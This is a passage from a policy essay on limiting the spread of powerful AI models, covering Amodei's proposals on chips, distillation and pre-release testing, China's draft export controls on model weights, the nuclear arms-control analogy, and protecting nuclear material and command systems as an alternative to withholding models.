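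### Amodei's three proposals

In his July 2026 post for Anthropic, Amodei opposed a ban, arguing that the people likely to misuse a model are probably not legitimate American businesses. He proposed three other measures.

1. The United States should not sell powerful chips or chipmaking equipment to China, and should stop smuggling. Amodei thinks that China makes too few chips of its own to train better models than the American ones.
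2. Governments should deter large-scale distillation, which he says lets Chinese developers come within months of the American frontier with fewer chips.
3. All sufficiently capable models, open and closed, should have to undergo testing for cyber, biological and alignment risks before release. He thinks this would have to be global, and that China might agree because it also has reason to fear AI-designed biological weapons.

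The first two could matter more than any one company's decision to withhold a model, because they would lengthen L, the wait for an equivalent. If that wait rose from four months to twelve, withholding could avoid up to a full year's harm instead of four months' worth. Fewer chips and less distillation might also slow a rival's development of secret military models, which is Amodei's main purpose. They would not affect models that are already public. American policy has moved partly in the other direction. Commey reports that since January 2026 officials have considered exports of H200-class chips to eligible Chinese users case by case, instead of presuming refusal.

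The third proposal addresses misuse more directly. It leaves out nuclear risks, though a government could add the tests already run by the NNSA, the US agency that maintains the nuclear stockpile. It also does not specify which test results should stop a release, so a developer could find that a model is dangerous and publish it anyway.

### China's draft limits

China could limit open release more effectively than the United States could, because Chinese companies publish most of the leading open-weight models. Reuters reported that China's commerce ministry had met AI companies to discuss restricting foreign access. Transpacifica's *Is China about to constrain open AI models?* observed that withdrawing weights already online would have no practical effect, because copies would remain.

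On 16 October 2026, the commerce and science ministries proposed adding 23 AI technologies to China's list of restricted and prohibited exports. According to ChinaTalk, exporting the core technology of a large model, including its weights, would require a licence if the model met any of these conditions:

- it took at least 10²⁶ operations to train
- it had at least 2 trillion parameters
- it ranked among the world's top ten on some recognised measure.

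No released Chinese model was thought to have reached the first threshold by 20 October, but Kimi K3, with 2.8 trillion parameters, exceeds the second. The draft would also ban some exports outright. According to Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026), these include AI technology for generating malicious code that can attack defence or core government systems.

China's proposed export controls may have little effect on open release. The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer (2026) explains, in *China Proposes Expanded Export Controls On AI, Biomedicine And Solar PV Technologies*, that technology that is already public is exempt. Jincheng Tongda & Neal (2026), a Beijing law firm, says the commerce ministry has suggested automatic licences for open-sourcing. Automatic approval would give officials a record of releases without stopping any. ChinaTalk warns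 that companies might rush to release models before the rule takes effect, or build them with just under 2 trillion parameters.

The proposal was still a draft in early December. Since October, a temporary rule has required companies to register exports, including licensing model weights to foreign users, but Akin says it is unsettled which activities companies must register. In *No, China isn't killing its open AI (yet)*, Thorbecke interprets the draft as a signal that Beijing could cut off the supply, though it isn't doing so now. If Beijing did cut it off, L would lengthen for everyone, and an American company's decision to publish or withhold would matter much more.

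### Whether nuclear arms control is a useful model

Amodei has compared the most powerful AI models to nuclear material that someone could turn into a weapon, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, often cites the IAEA when asked how to regulate AI. A Russian-language essay on this comparison in Minval, an Azerbaijani news site, argues that nuclear history can inspire AI regulation but doesn't provide a model ready to copy. Governments can track nuclear material far more easily than the components of AI. States made nuclear weapons and keep them under tight control, while private companies build most AI and have commercial reasons to spread it.

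Inspectors who keep careful accounts may detect the theft of 25 kg of uranium-235 because the store then holds 25 kg less. Copying a model's weights leaves the original file unchanged, so nothing is missing. A thief also can't turn one bomb's worth of uranium into two, whereas someone with one copy of a model can make a thousand for almost nothing.

Chips are a better match for nuclear material because inspectors can count them. The essay mentions a proposal by Haydn Belfield, a researcher at Google DeepMind, to allow powerful chips only in states with adequate domestic regulation. The proposal could slow the training of dangerous models. Policing the dozen or so chips that can hold a published model as large as Kimi K3 would be much harder, and more efficient models could require even fewer chips.

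Arms control was also less successful than the comparison implies. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 states might have nuclear weapons within a decade, and today nine do. But the essay attributes much of that restraint to superpower pressure and the cost of the weapons. The United States pressed South Korea and Taiwan to stop their programs, while Sweden and Switzerland gave theirs up partly because of the expense. India, Israel, Pakistan and North Korea built weapons anyway. Inspections and treaties did not stop determined states from building a bomb, so they are unlikely to stop such states from keeping a model file, which is much easier.

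AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* warns that the non-proliferation analogy could lead people to expect too much control over the spread of models. This criticism is fair for plans to control published weights, but less persuasive for unpublished ones, which a company can lock up and a government can inspect. It is also less persuasive for agreements on conduct, such as a promise to keep humans in control of nuclear launches, because they don't depend on counting copies of a model.

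### Protecting the material and the command systems

A government can also let the release go ahead and make likely targets harder to attack. For a rough comparison, take the earlier nuclear terrorism example, in which a group had a 0.15 per cent chance of building a bomb without a model and a 0.675 per cent chance with one that helped at every step. Suppose that one such group tries each year, and that an equivalent model appears four months after the planned release.

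| Response | Chance of at least one bomb in three years |
|---|---|
| Release, with no other change | 2.0% |
| Withhold the model | 1.8% |
| Release, and halve the chance of getting material at once | 1.0% |
| Release, and halve the chance of getting material after two years | 1.7% |

These inputs are invented, and they favour withholding by assuming that a model would greatly help with obtaining material and building the bomb. Even so, protecting the material better achieves more than withholding, because it still works after another developer publishes a model. The result would change if L were much longer or if better protection could not be achieved.

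Past efforts suggest that large improvements are possible. The Nuclear Threat Initiative counted 52 countries with at least a kilogram of weapons-usable nuclear material in 1992 and 22 in 2020. The remaining material may be harder to remove because much of it belongs to states that want to keep it. Guards also can't stop a government from making its own uranium for a bomb. The equivalent measures against such a state are inspections and controls on parts for enrichment plants, and these fail when the state shuts inspectors out.

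Withholding a model helps nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) even less. The American modernisation programme takes at least ten years, and a four-month delay is about 3 per cent of that time. Prompt repairs, independent communication links and human checks on warnings also protect against closed models, stolen models and human hackers. The work is enormously expensive, though, and may introduce new flaws. A smaller nuclear state may not be able to afford it.

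A developer can decide on its own to withhold a dangerous model, and for a few months this may be the only protection available. Other protections, such as moving uranium out of a poorly guarded building or giving a submarine a second radio, require a government. It can take these steps before a dangerous model appears and without knowing which company will publish it.
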